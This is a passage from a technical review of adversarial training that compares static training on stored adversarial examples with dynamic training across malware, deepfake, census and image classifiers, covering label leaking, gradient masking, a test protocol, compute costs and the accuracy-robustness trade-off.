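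### Attackers without access to the network

Thakur and colleagues conclude that retraining is an adequate defence in practice, because continuous access to a network's architecture and gradients is "a very strong assumption". Their fixed-set results support this for an attacker who has only the source model and reuses adversarial examples made on it. But an attacker can adapt to the retrained network without seeing its parameters.

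Hoang, Pham and Bui (2025), in *Mal-D2GAN*, tested such an attacker on malware detectors. They represented each program by 160 yes-or-no features based on the system functions it calls. The attacker could only add features, since removing one might break the malware. A generator network proposed the additions. It learned from a substitute detector trained to copy the real detector's answers, so the attacker needed those answers but not the real detector's gradients.

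After retraining on the adversarial examples, all five detectors caught 100% of them. When the attacker retrained the generator against the new detectors, four of them caught less than 1% of the malware, and the fifth caught 14.7%. The experiment shows that hiding the gradients is not enough, though the numbers may not carry over to real malware because Hoang and colleagues changed lists of features rather than working programs.

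They also repeated the attack with two older generators. The retrained random forest, one of the five detectors, caught 100% of the new examples from one older generator, 17.0% from the other, and 0.3% from their own. A vendor who re-attacked it with only the first of the older generators would have concluded that retraining worked.

An attacker may not even need to see the target model's outputs. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a company that publishes one model but deploys another, trained in the same way from a different random seed. Attacks that changed ten bytes succeeded 90% of the time on the model they were made for and 35% of the time on a separately trained one. An attacker can improve on the 35% by training several substitute models and finding a change that fools all of them. The retraining with a new seed did not use adversarial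 examples, but an attacker who knows a company's fine-tuning procedure could also apply it to the substitutes.

### Fitting the stored perturbations

For each image, static training lowers the loss at only two points, the clean input and its stored adversarial version. In the linear example, this led to sign reversal. A deep network can also keep using the fragile feature and treat the stored pattern as a special case.

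In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five deepfake detectors from scratch on 80% clean and 20% adversarial images, with a budget of 9/255. They tested them on adversarial images made to attack the same architectures without adversarial training. Detectors trained on PGD images misclassified at most 0.3% of the PGD test images, but between 7% and 43% of the FGSM ones. FGSM is the weaker attack at the same budget (it fooled the undefended detectors on 71.7% of images, compared with 99.6% for PGD). A detector that resisted every change within the budget would have resisted both attacks, so these detectors must have learned something specific to PGD.

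Training on examples from all three of the study's attacks reduced the error rate on attacked images to 1.1%. Serrano and colleagues call this a "total white box case", but the attacks used the gradients of the undefended detectors, so the result only shows resistance to a fixed set of adversarial examples. The improvement also did not carry over to another collection of deepfakes, where the same detectors misclassified 59.1% of attacked images, compared with 53% without adversarial training. Some of these errors were not caused by the attacks, because the detectors were already less accurate on that collection.

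The researchers computed five universal perturbations for a GoogLeNet classifier, using the same images in a different order each time, and any two of the five were almost perpendicular. A network that has learned to ignore a fixed set of ten such perturbations may still be vulnerable to many others.

### Label leaking

The toy cat-and-dog example can show how a perturbation leaks the label. Suppose its images had a fifth pixel, which is always 0.5 in clean images and has a tiny positive weight in the source model. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it lowers this pixel to 0.4 in every cat and raises it to 0.6 in every dog. The fine-tuned network can label every stored example correctly from this one pixel, but a new attacker can fool it by moving the pixel the other way.

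Kurakin and colleagues call a label leaked when the network correctly classifies an adversarial example computed from the true label but misclassifies one computed from the same image without that label. They found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images when they attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues at a budget of 0.3. Nobody had noticed the leaking because the network made so many other errors under attack. Leaking disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are less predictable. This is a reason to store PGD examples rather than FGSM ones.

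Their other remedy, computing the perturbation from the predicted label, may not fully solve the problem for a fixed set. A source model with 92% clean accuracy predicts the true label for 92% of test images, and the perturbations for those images stay the same. The fifth pixel would still match the true label for 92% of the test images. The network could therefore still use the shortcut, but without the usual warning sign of higher accuracy on the fixed set than on clean images.

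*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports higher accuracy on adversarial images than on clean ones, even when the attack did not use true labels. It offers a different explanation, that after training on one-step attacks, a small step in the attack direction can lower the loss instead of raising it. Both effects may occur, but the shortcut seems more likely with stored examples because the source model's perturbations follow the same rule throughout training.

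A developer can test for leaking by taking the perturbation from an adversarial picture of a cat and adding it to a clean picture of a dog. This perturbation makes the source model less likely to predict "cat", so if the fine-tuned network classifies the dog as "cat", it is using the perturbation to predict the label.

### Gradient masking

Label leaking inflates fixed-set accuracy. Gradient masking inflates re-attack accuracy because the network's gradients do not lead the attack to the damaging changes that still exist within the budget.

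Rounding can cause gradient masking. If the true label's logit exceeds all the others by more than about 104, the other probabilities round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and so does the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged, and the network appears perfectly robust. Long fine-tuning on a fixed set pushes logits apart because widening the gap keeps lowering the loss. An attack that maximises the difference between logits instead of the cross-entropy avoids this problem.

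Static training on FGSM examples lowers the loss at the clean image and at the stored adversarial image, but it can also hide weaknesses between them. If the loss rises and then falls again between the two images, a new FGSM step in a similar direction may skip over the damaging perturbations. PGD, or FGSM with a smaller budget, could find them.

Nguyen and colleagues deliberately used masking as a defence by adding random noise to an MNIST classifier's logits. Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 0.03% to 93.6%, but accuracy under FGSM was still only 0.7%. The noise disrupted an attack that relies on small differences between logits but did not make the classifier more robust to larger changes. When the attacker averaged 5,000 noisy outputs, accuracy under Carlini–Wagner fell to 82.1%. An attacker with the parameters could also leave out the noise and push each example a little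 further past the decision boundary, but the researchers did not test this.

Testing with a weak attack can exaggerate a gain in robustness or hide a loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and measured its robustness after each epoch with both FGSM and DeepFool. The FGSM measurements exaggerated the improvement and did not show a drop in robustness after the first epoch that was visible with DeepFool.

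### A test protocol

No single test can detect all of these problems, so a developer should run the following tests on held-out inputs, and run them on the source model too as a baseline.

| Test | What the attacker uses | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-set accuracy | The source model | The network resists this attack when the attacker makes it on the source model |
| White-box re-attack with restarts | The fine-tuned network's parameters | The network resists the gradient attacks tried, within the stated budget |
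| Transfer attacks | Other networks trained for the same task | The network resists attackers who have similar substitutes but cannot query it |
| Unseen attack types | Parameters or answers, depending on the attack | The protection extends beyond the attack used in training |
| Larger and smaller budgets | The fine-tuned network's parameters | The protection holds up to a stated size of change |

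The speech recognition defence in *TransferBreaker* (2026) trains the fine-tuned model on perturbations made against its base model. Accuracy on a fixed set of adversarial examples is a suitable measure for this kind of defence. However, the defence was less robust when the attacker used the fine-tuned model's own gradients, so anyone who bases a claim on fixed-set accuracy should name the source model and the attack.

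For the white-box re-attack, the developer should run PGD from several random starting points and count an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly every time. If every image has a damaging change but each run has a 30% chance of finding it, one run gives an apparent accuracy of 70%, while ten independent runs give about 3%. The number of restarts, like the number of steps, should increase until accuracy stops falling. For attacks without a fixed budget, such as DeepFool, the useful result is the share of images fooled within ε, or the typical size of the change.

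Transfer attacks should come from separately trained networks, including some given the same static fine-tuning with a different random seed. Transfer attacks also help detect gradient masking. An attacker with the fine-tuned network's parameters can do everything a transfer attacker can, so if transfer attacks succeed more often than the white-box attack, the white-box attack is failing to find some changes that fool the network.

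The unseen attacks should include at least one that uses only the network's outputs, since misleading gradients cannot affect it. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) compares three such attacks: SimBA, Square and its own, RLAB. A model retrained on SimBA examples had an error rate of 88.6% under RLAB, and one retrained on Square examples had 97.8%. A model retrained on RLAB examples had an error rate of 7.8% under SimBA but 51.6% under Square. Good results against one unseen attack are therefore weak evidence about another. Similarly, when Serrano and colleagues trained on two of their three attacks and tested on the third, the error rate was between 30% and 36%, compared with 1.1% after training on all three.

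Finally, the developer should plot accuracy against the size of the budget, from zero to well above the training value. Accuracy should never rise as the budget grows. Rivas and Frank's statically trained logistic regression behaved as expected: a new attack succeeded 15.4% of the time at a budget of 0.1 and 32.2% at 0.2. For images with pixels between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than always giving the most common label. If measured accuracy is higher than that, the attack is faulty, and the developer should fix it before trusting the white-box results at smaller budgets.

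## Static and dynamic training compared

Dynamically trained networks also fail against some new attacks, so the weaknesses described in the previous section are a reason to avoid static training only if dynamic training does better on the same data. Rivas and Frank tested both methods on Adult Income, a set of 45,222 census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

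### A direct test on census records

The attacker may change six numeric fields, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to ε standard deviations each. The categorical fields, such as occupation, stay fixed. For static training, Rivas and Frank used the set described earlier, which contains the clean records and ten PGD copies of each, made against a frozen model. For dynamic training, they ran ten-step PGD against the current model on every batch and trained only on the resulting adversarial examples, so α = 1. They then attacked each trained model directly with PGD.

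The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else. Guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Test budget ε | Ordinary training | Static training | Dynamic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0 (clean) | 76.45% | 69.56% | 74.02% |
| Logistic regression | 0.1 | 73.08% | 54.98% | 73.28% |
| Logistic regression | 0.2 | 68.82% | 40.38% | 72.54% |
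| Logistic regression | 0.3 | 64.12% | 29.58% | 71.88% |
| Small neural network | 0 (clean) | 78.27% | 78.61% | 77.53% |
| Small neural network | 0.1 | 73.77% | 34.12% | 76.61% |
| Small neural network | 0.2 | 68.58% | 13.17% | 75.55% |
| Small neural network | 0.3 | 62.75% | 4.45% | 74.20% |

Static training left both models more vulnerable to attack than they were with no defence. At ε = 0.3, the attack turned 93.61% of the statically trained network's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 18.64% for the undefended network and 3.30% for the dynamically trained one.

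Changing the decision threshold would not have made the statically trained models robust. Rivas and Frank also measured how often each model scores a random high earner above a random low earner. The statically trained network did so 91% of the time on clean records but only 2% at ε = 0.3.

These results look like the sign reversal in the worked example, though this is a conjecture because the paper does not report the models' weights. Logistic regression, which must use the same weights for clean and stored records, lost about 7 points of clean balanced accuracy. The neural network kept its clean accuracy, the highest in the table, but lost almost all of its accuracy under attack.

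The high adversarial weight, about 0.91 if every record counts equally, may also have contributed. In the two-feature example, static training improved re-attack accuracy at α = 0.5 but reduced it below the source model's at α = 0.8. A lower weight might therefore have done less damage here, but Rivas and Frank did not vary it. A high weight can't be harmful in itself, because their dynamic training used α = 1, so the harm would have to come from combining a high weight with examples that no longer match the model's weaknesses. Static training also doesn't always make a model easier to attack. In the image experiments of Thakur and colleagues, which used one adversarial image per clean one, FGSM fooled the retrained networks less often than the originals.

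The experiment covers one dataset and two small models. The static figures are averages with no results for individual random seeds, so their spread is unknown, although gaps of 40 to 70 points at ε = 0.3 are probably too large to be due to differences between seeds. The test attack used a single random start. A stronger attack might lower the dynamically trained network's 74.20%, but it would not improve the static results.

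The training attack could move a feature by at most 0.10, but that limit doesn't explain the collapse, because the static models were already 18 and 40 points behind the undefended ones at a test budget of 0.1. The attack has no random element, so if Rivas and Frank also used it to make the fixed set, all ten stored copies of a record would be identical. The paper does not give the attack settings used to make that set.

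### Image classifiers and transferred attacks

*A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* compares the two methods on images, using both white-box and transfer attacks. To build the fixed set, the researchers attacked an undefended classifier with FGSM, PGD and a single-step attack that targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability. They then trained a new classifier on these examples and the clean images. With three adversarial versions of each clean image, α would be 0.75 if every image counted equally.

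Their own dynamic method trains two networks together. A generator takes an image and outputs a perturbation within the budget, and a classifier trains on the clean and perturbed images, weighted equally. The generator takes several gradient steps to raise the classifier's loss for each step the classifier takes to lower it. They also trained a classifier dynamically with ordinary PGD.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/256. For the last three columns, the attacker ran PGD on a separate network, trained from a different random seed, and transferred the resulting adversarial examples.

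| Training | Clean | White-box PGD | PGD from an undefended network | PGD from a PGD-trained network | PGD from a generator-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 1.3% | 22.9% | 75.1% | 55.3% |
| Static | 87.2% | 11.4% | 85.2% | 67.4% | 71.0% |
| Dynamic, PGD | 75.3% | 41.2% | 74.2% | 55.7% | 73.1% |
| Dynamic, generator | 91.1% | 44.3% | 79.5% | 74.0% | 66.7% |

Dynamic training did much better than static training against white-box attacks. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the static network scored 0.0% under PGD, compared with 87.1% for the generator method and 92.9% for PGD training. Under white-box FGSM, the static network scored 2.5% and the undefended network 23.7%, so static training was again worse than no defense against one attack. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, the static network scored 2.7% under PGD and the generator-trained network 38.0%.

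The generator method's 44.3% on CIFAR-10 may overstate its robustness, because the researchers tested it with only ten steps of PGD. One of Zhang and colleagues' networks passed that test but then failed against AutoAttack. Both methods' figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, however, and the static network's is only 11.4%.

The transfer results are mixed, and the researchers drew no conclusion about which method defends better against transfer attacks. The static network did best on PGD examples from an undefended network, an attack that closely resembles the one used to make its training set. Its accuracy on them was only 2 points below its clean accuracy. On examples from a PGD-trained network, however, its accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 75.1% for the undefended classifier. The static network's lower clean accuracy explains only part of that gap.

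The comparison may also overstate the robustness of static training. The researchers observed that transferred examples usually work best when they come from a network trained by the same method as the target. Both dynamically trained networks were tested against examples from such a network, and on CIFAR-10 these examples gave each its lowest transfer score. The static network was never tested against examples from a second statically trained network, although an attacker who knew the procedure could easily train one.

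### Ensemble adversarial training

Ensemble adversarial training combines the two approaches by alternating between attacks on the current network and attacks on a few frozen ones. Tramèr and colleagues replaced half the images in each batch with adversarial versions, all made with single-step attacks.

Ensemble adversarial training uses frozen networks because training can curve a network's loss surface in a way that weakens single-step attacks on that network, but it cannot affect attacks computed on other networks. Tramèr and colleagues measured this weakening on ImageNet. The loss from a single-step attack was 19% of the loss from an iterative attack for an ordinary Inception v3 classifier and 7% after single-step adversarial training, so the single-step attack had become weaker. Under ensemble adversarial training, the figure was 13% with two frozen networks and 18% with three.

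Separately trained networks share many weaknesses, so learning to classify adversarial examples computed on frozen networks also gives some protection against an attacker who computes examples on another network.

The table shows error rates on ImageNet with a budget of 16/256. The last column gives the worst result across 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

| Network | Training | Clean error | White-box single-step error | Worst transfer error |
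|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Single-step dynamic | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Single-step dynamic | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two frozen networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

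The larger network, Inception ResNet v2, gained the most. Its worst transfer error was only 7.4 points above the clean error of the ordinary version. Single-step dynamic training looks better than the ensemble method in the single-step column for both networks, but it leaves them more exposed to transfer attacks, so white-box results alone can mislead.

The researchers' Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 defences in the first round of the NIPS 2017 competition on adversarial examples, where other teams chose the attacks. It classified 95.3% of those teams' adversarial images correctly, and 97.9% of the clean ones. The organisers had deliberately picked easy images and the attacks date from 2017, so the result is weak evidence of how the network would fare against newer transfer attacks.

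Ensemble adversarial training does not stop iterative white-box attacks. Its perturbations come from frozen networks and from a one-step attack on the current network, so training never searches the rest of the perturbation budget around each image for changes that fool the current network. Tramèr and colleagues report that iterative white-box attacks succeeded about as often as they did after single-step dynamic training, where a two-step attack produced a 58.3% error rate on Inception v3.

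They also introduced a single-step attack that gets around a curved loss surface. It moves every pixel by half the budget in a random direction, then computes the gradient there and uses the other half for a normal step. This raised the error of the single-step-trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%, a larger increase than two ordinary steps produced. The ensemble-trained networks had similar error rates under the new attack. A developer could replace the single-step attacks on the current network with PGD, but this would bring back most of the computation of ordinary dynamic training.

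Fresh adversarial examples do not help a network much against white-box attacks if they were made against a different network. Liao (2018), in *Simultaneous Adversarial Training*, trained two networks together to guess people's age group from photographs. At every step, each network trained on clean images and on new examples made against the other network, but never on examples made against itself. After training, the networks correctly classified 52.4% and 43.3% of each other's adversarial images, not far below their 56.3% and 51.8% on clean ones. But the training raised their accuracy under white-box attacks only from 4.3% to 7.2% and from 8.8% to 12.6%.

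### The cost in gradient passes

The main argument for static training is that it requires less computation than dynamic training. A convenient unit of computation is the gradient pass, which runs one input forward through the network and the gradient back. Let N be the number of training inputs, E the number of epochs and K the number of attack steps.

- Ordinary training takes one pass per input per epoch, or NE in total.
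- Static training on paired batches takes NK passes to build the fixed set and 2NE to train on it, or N(K + 2E).
- Dynamic training on paired batches takes K attack passes and two training passes per input per epoch, or NE(K + 2).
- Dynamic training with α = 1 leaves out the clean pass and takes NE(K + 1).

With ten-step PGD on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, ten epochs of static training take 50,000 × (10 + 20) = 1.5 million passes. Ten epochs of dynamic training on paired batches take 50,000 × 10 × 12 = 6 million. The ratio depends heavily on the number of epochs:

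| Epochs | Static, passes per input | Dynamic, passes per input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 60 | 3 |
| 10 | 30 | 120 | 4 |
| 40 | 90 | 480 | 5.3 |

For a single epoch, static training saves nothing, because both methods attack each input once. As the number of epochs grows, the ratio approaches (K + 2)/2, which is 6 for ten-step PGD. With FGSM, where K = 1, it never exceeds 1.5, so a developer who plans to store FGSM examples could generate fresh ones for little more. (An attack pass costs somewhat less than a training pass, since it doesn't need the gradients of the weights, so these ratios slightly overstate the saving.)

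Static training saves more computation when the developer trains several networks on the same fixed set. Trying five values of α for ten epochs each takes 10 + 5 × 20 = 110 passes per input with static training and 600 with dynamic training. Measuring re-attack accuracy adds the same number of passes to both, because each network needs its own attack.

Storing many adversarial copies of each input can cancel static training's saving in computation. In the experiment by Rivas and Frank, generating ten copies with ten-step PGD would take 100 passes per record. Each epoch would then take 11 training passes, one for the clean record and ten for its copies. Over 40 epochs, the most they allowed for their main models, the total is 540 passes per record, including those used to generate the copies. Dynamic training with α = 1 takes 40 × 11 = 440. If both methods ran for all 40 epochs, the static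 models took more passes to train than the dynamic ones that outperformed them. Rivas and Frank did not record running times and make no claim about efficiency.

Ensemble adversarial training can also reduce the number of attack passes. The developer can compute the attacks on the frozen networks in advance, so with two frozen networks only every third batch needs a new attack. But Tramèr and colleagues needed 280 epochs to train Inception v3 this way, compared with 187 for the earlier single-step version. They attribute this to harder examples and to smaller batches, which they used because they did not compute the attacks in advance and had to fit all the networks into memory. At these epoch counts, the extra training would have outweighed the saving in attack passes, although larger batches might have reduced the number of extra epochs.

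### Dynamic fine-tuning as a cheaper alternative

Dynamic training can start from an ordinarily trained network. In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) fine-tuned such networks on fresh PGD examples for only ten epochs. The learning rate starts low to preserve what the network learned from clean images, then rises for a few epochs and falls quickly.

They chose a short schedule because long PGD training overfits. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy on attacked training images kept rising after the learning rate dropped, while accuracy on attacked test images peaked early and then declined. Holding the learning rate longer at each level made the overfitting worse.

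The table compares the paper's method with PGD training from scratch on the same kind of network. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 2/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD from scratch | 62% | 20.5% | about 5,000 minutes |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | Dynamic fine-tuning | 68.2% | 23.3% | 486 minutes |
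| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | PGD from scratch | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 hours |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Dynamic fine-tuning | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 hours |

Jeddi and colleagues describe the saving in training time as 8 to 10 times. Their fine-tuning times appear to leave out the ordinary training that came first, which took about 750 minutes for the CIFAR-100 network. Including it reduces the saving on CIFAR-100 to about four times. The larger figure applies to a developer who already has a trained network, which static fine-tuning also requires.

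For that developer, the difference in compute between the methods is fairly small compared with the source model's original training. Ten epochs of dynamic fine-tuning with ten-step PGD and α = 1 take 110 passes per input, while ten epochs of static fine-tuning on paired batches take 30. Static fine-tuning would therefore save 80 passes per input, less than half of the 200 used in the CIFAR networks' 200 epochs of ordinary training.

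Fine-tuning also lets the developer start from a model that would take too much compute to retrain dynamically. Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 previously trained with around a billion extra images. Fine-tuning on ImageNet alone gave 74.5% clean accuracy and 50.5% accuracy under PGD, both higher than PGD training from scratch on ImageNet.

There is stronger evidence that fine-tuning saves time than that it improves robustness. The time saving follows mostly from running fewer epochs, but the robustness figures come from a single 20-step attack, and testing with AutoAttack might change the ranking. The networks trained from scratch may also have suffered from the overfitting that Jeddi and colleagues describe, in which case stopping their training early might have closed some of the gap. On ImageNet, PGD training from scratch was 2 points more robust than fine-tuning.

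Some dynamic methods take even less compute. In the same paper's comparison, single-step training from a random starting point took 12 hours on ImageNet and reached 43.5% accuracy under PGD, about the same as fine-tuning, but its clean accuracy was only 61.0%. Single-step methods can also produce a bent loss surface, so a developer who uses one should check the result with a strong iterative attack.

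### Which attackers each method suits

Static training is reasonable when the attacker is likely to reuse examples made against a known source model, such as a public classifier that a company has fine-tuned in private. The CIFAR-10 result of 85.2% against examples from an undefended network suggests that a fixed set can work well in this case. Static training is also a quick response to a particular set of adversarial examples already in circulation.

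This protection works only if the attacker cannot query the new network freely, as the malware experiment in the previous section showed. The company should also compare the source model and the fine-tuned model under a white-box attack before deployment. If static training has lowered accuracy under attack, as it did on the census data, a leak of the new parameters would do more damage than a leak of the old ones.

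Ensemble adversarial training suits defence against an attacker who can train similar networks but has no access to the target. The frozen networks should have different architectures. It also makes sense to include one trained by the defender's own procedure, since a well-informed attacker would train a substitute the same way. Tramèr and colleagues did not test attackers who can query the network, but they point out that if the network returns confidence scores, such an attacker can use them to estimate the gradient and then run the randomised single-step attack.

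If the developer plans to publish the parameters, or has to assume that someone will steal them, multi-step dynamic training is the only one of these methods with good evidence behind it. If a trained network already exists, dynamic fine-tuning is the natural choice. The protection is still partial. On CIFAR-10, the dynamically trained networks compared in this section misclassified about half or more of the images under white-box PGD.

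A dynamically trained network can make more errors under a transfer attack than a statically trained one, even if it loses less accuracy, because its clean accuracy may be lower. On examples transferred from an undefended network, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network lost only about 1 point, compared with 2 for the statically trained one, but it still scored 11 points lower because its clean accuracy was only 75.3%. Dynamic training is therefore not always the safer choice when the threat is uncertain, even though an attacker with the parameters can also run a transfer attack.

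## What the training costs in clean accuracy

In the CIFAR-10 comparison above, static training and PGD training both lowered clean accuracy. Adversarial training can cause such losses in three ways. The network may stop relying on features that predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to change. It may have too little data or capacity to learn both clean and adversarial inputs. Fine-tuning may overwrite what the source model had learned about clean images.

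Dynamic training keeps pushing the network to give up fragile features, because each new attack exploits any that the network still uses. A network trained on stored examples can often keep these features and learn the stored perturbations as exceptions. A shortage of data or capacity can affect both methods, but static training needs less of each because the network has to fit only two points per image instead of every change within the budget. Overwriting can happen whenever the developer starts from a trained network, whether the adversarial examples are stored or new.

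An approximation for small budgets makes the difference in pressure on fragile features clearer. Wei, Zhao and Li (2023), in *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters*, expand the adversarial loss to first order. For an ℓ∞ attack on the current network, the weighted loss becomes

(1 − α) · L(x) + α · L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + αε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

where ‖∇ₓL‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dynamic training therefore adds a penalty on the network's sensitivity to every pixel. With a stored perturbation δᵢ, the same expansion gives L(xᵢ) + α · δᵢ · ∇ₓL, which penalises the slope of the loss in only one direction per image. The network can escape this penalty by flattening the loss in that direction. It can even make the loss slope downwards there, which is the sign reversal of the worked example.

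### Accurate features that an attacker can reverse

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1.

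With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature barely predicts the label. But the average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can barely change the strong feature but can shift every weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time.

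Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p) under this attack. For p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy gets at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% gets at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% both on clean data and under attack.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the strong feature and the weak ones disagree. They disagree on about 5% of clean inputs, where the weak features are right, and on about 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong feature is right. A classifier cannot tell these clean and attacked inputs apart, so if it gets the clean ones right, it must get the attacked ones wrong. More training data cannot help, because the proof holds even when the distribution is fully known.

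Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that the perturbations allowed in practice are too small for people to notice, so a person is both an accurate and a robust classifier, and the two goals cannot conflict in principle. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. If so, the human example shows only that a robust classifier can reach human accuracy, and a network above that level may still lose accuracy when it is made robust.

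*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) bases its argument on measured distances between images. It calls a dataset r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance found between two training images of different classes, after a few duplicated or very noisy images were removed from the last two datasets. Every test image was somewhat further than this from the training images of other classes.

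| Dataset | Smallest distance | Usual budget | Distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset with broader classes) | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

Suppose a classifier gives each image the label of the class with the closest member. If the classes are at least 2r apart, an attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it closer to its own class than to any other, so the classifier labels both the original and the perturbed image correctly. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on perturbations. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic. They add that the task of Tsipras and colleagues lacks this separation because its normal distributions have unlimited tails and its strong feature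 is sometimes wrong.

This argument has a gap, because the proof requires a classifier that has every possible member of each class. With only the training images, a new picture of a cat may be closest to a picture of a dog, however well the two classes are separated. A sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would also pass the distance test, even though no classifier does well on both clean and attacked inputs from that distribution. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, two examples from opposite classes differ by a random amount in every feature, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The ℓ∞ distance between them is the largest of these differences, so even the closest pair would be more than 4 apart, over 60 times the budget of 0.06.

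Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, while the theorem concerns whole distributions. Their result still rules out the simplest explanation of the trade-off, that the budget lets the attacker turn one known image into another of a different class, but it does not show that anyone could learn the robust classifier from the available data. Theorists have also kept finding cases where the conflict is inherent. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that in its setting, outside a special case, adversarial training loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

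### Correct examples that make the answer worse

Raghunathan and colleagues instead attribute the drop in clean accuracy to limited training data. They show that adding correctly labeled examples can raise clean error even when a perfectly accurate and robust solution exists.

The simplest case is a linear model that predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃. The true parameters are (1, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with a target of 1. Many parameter settings fit this input. Training yields the one with the smallest Euclidean length, (0, 0, 1), in which only θ₁ is wrong.

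The developer now adds the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, 1. The smallest setting that fits both inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 1). The estimate of θ₁ has improved, but θ₂, which was right before, is now off by 0.5. Suppose that in the test data x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, x₁² averages 1, and x₂² averages 10. The mean squared error then rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75.

The added example was correct, but it did not determine how to divide the target between θ₁ and θ₂, and the preference for small parameters led to a bad split. Also adding the input (1, −1, 0) would determine all three parameters and bring the error to zero.

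This analysis treats the extra examples as fixed, so it applies even better to a stored set than to one that changes during training. It suggests that a fixed adversarial set can lower clean accuracy even when no images are mislabelled and there are no fragile features to give up. Real networks do not minimise Euclidean length in this simple way, so the example shows a possible mechanism but not how large its effect would be.

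If limited data cause the loss, more data should reduce it. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between PGD training and ordinary training shrank as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues report an apparently opposite trend, in which adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. The two findings may come from different parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues describe concurrent theoretical work in which, for weak attackers, the gap first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero.

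Unlabelled images can help too. In robust self-training, the developer trains an ordinary network, uses it to label a large pool of unlabelled images, and then trains a second network on both sets with clean and adversarial losses. For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this never gives a higher clean error than ordinary training. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, a budget of 8/255 and 20-step PGD:

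| Training of a WideResNet-28-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with the unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD, with the unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with the unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised both accuracies for both dynamic methods, but the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy was still 3.4 points below ordinary training, and 4.6 points below ordinary training with the same unlabelled images.

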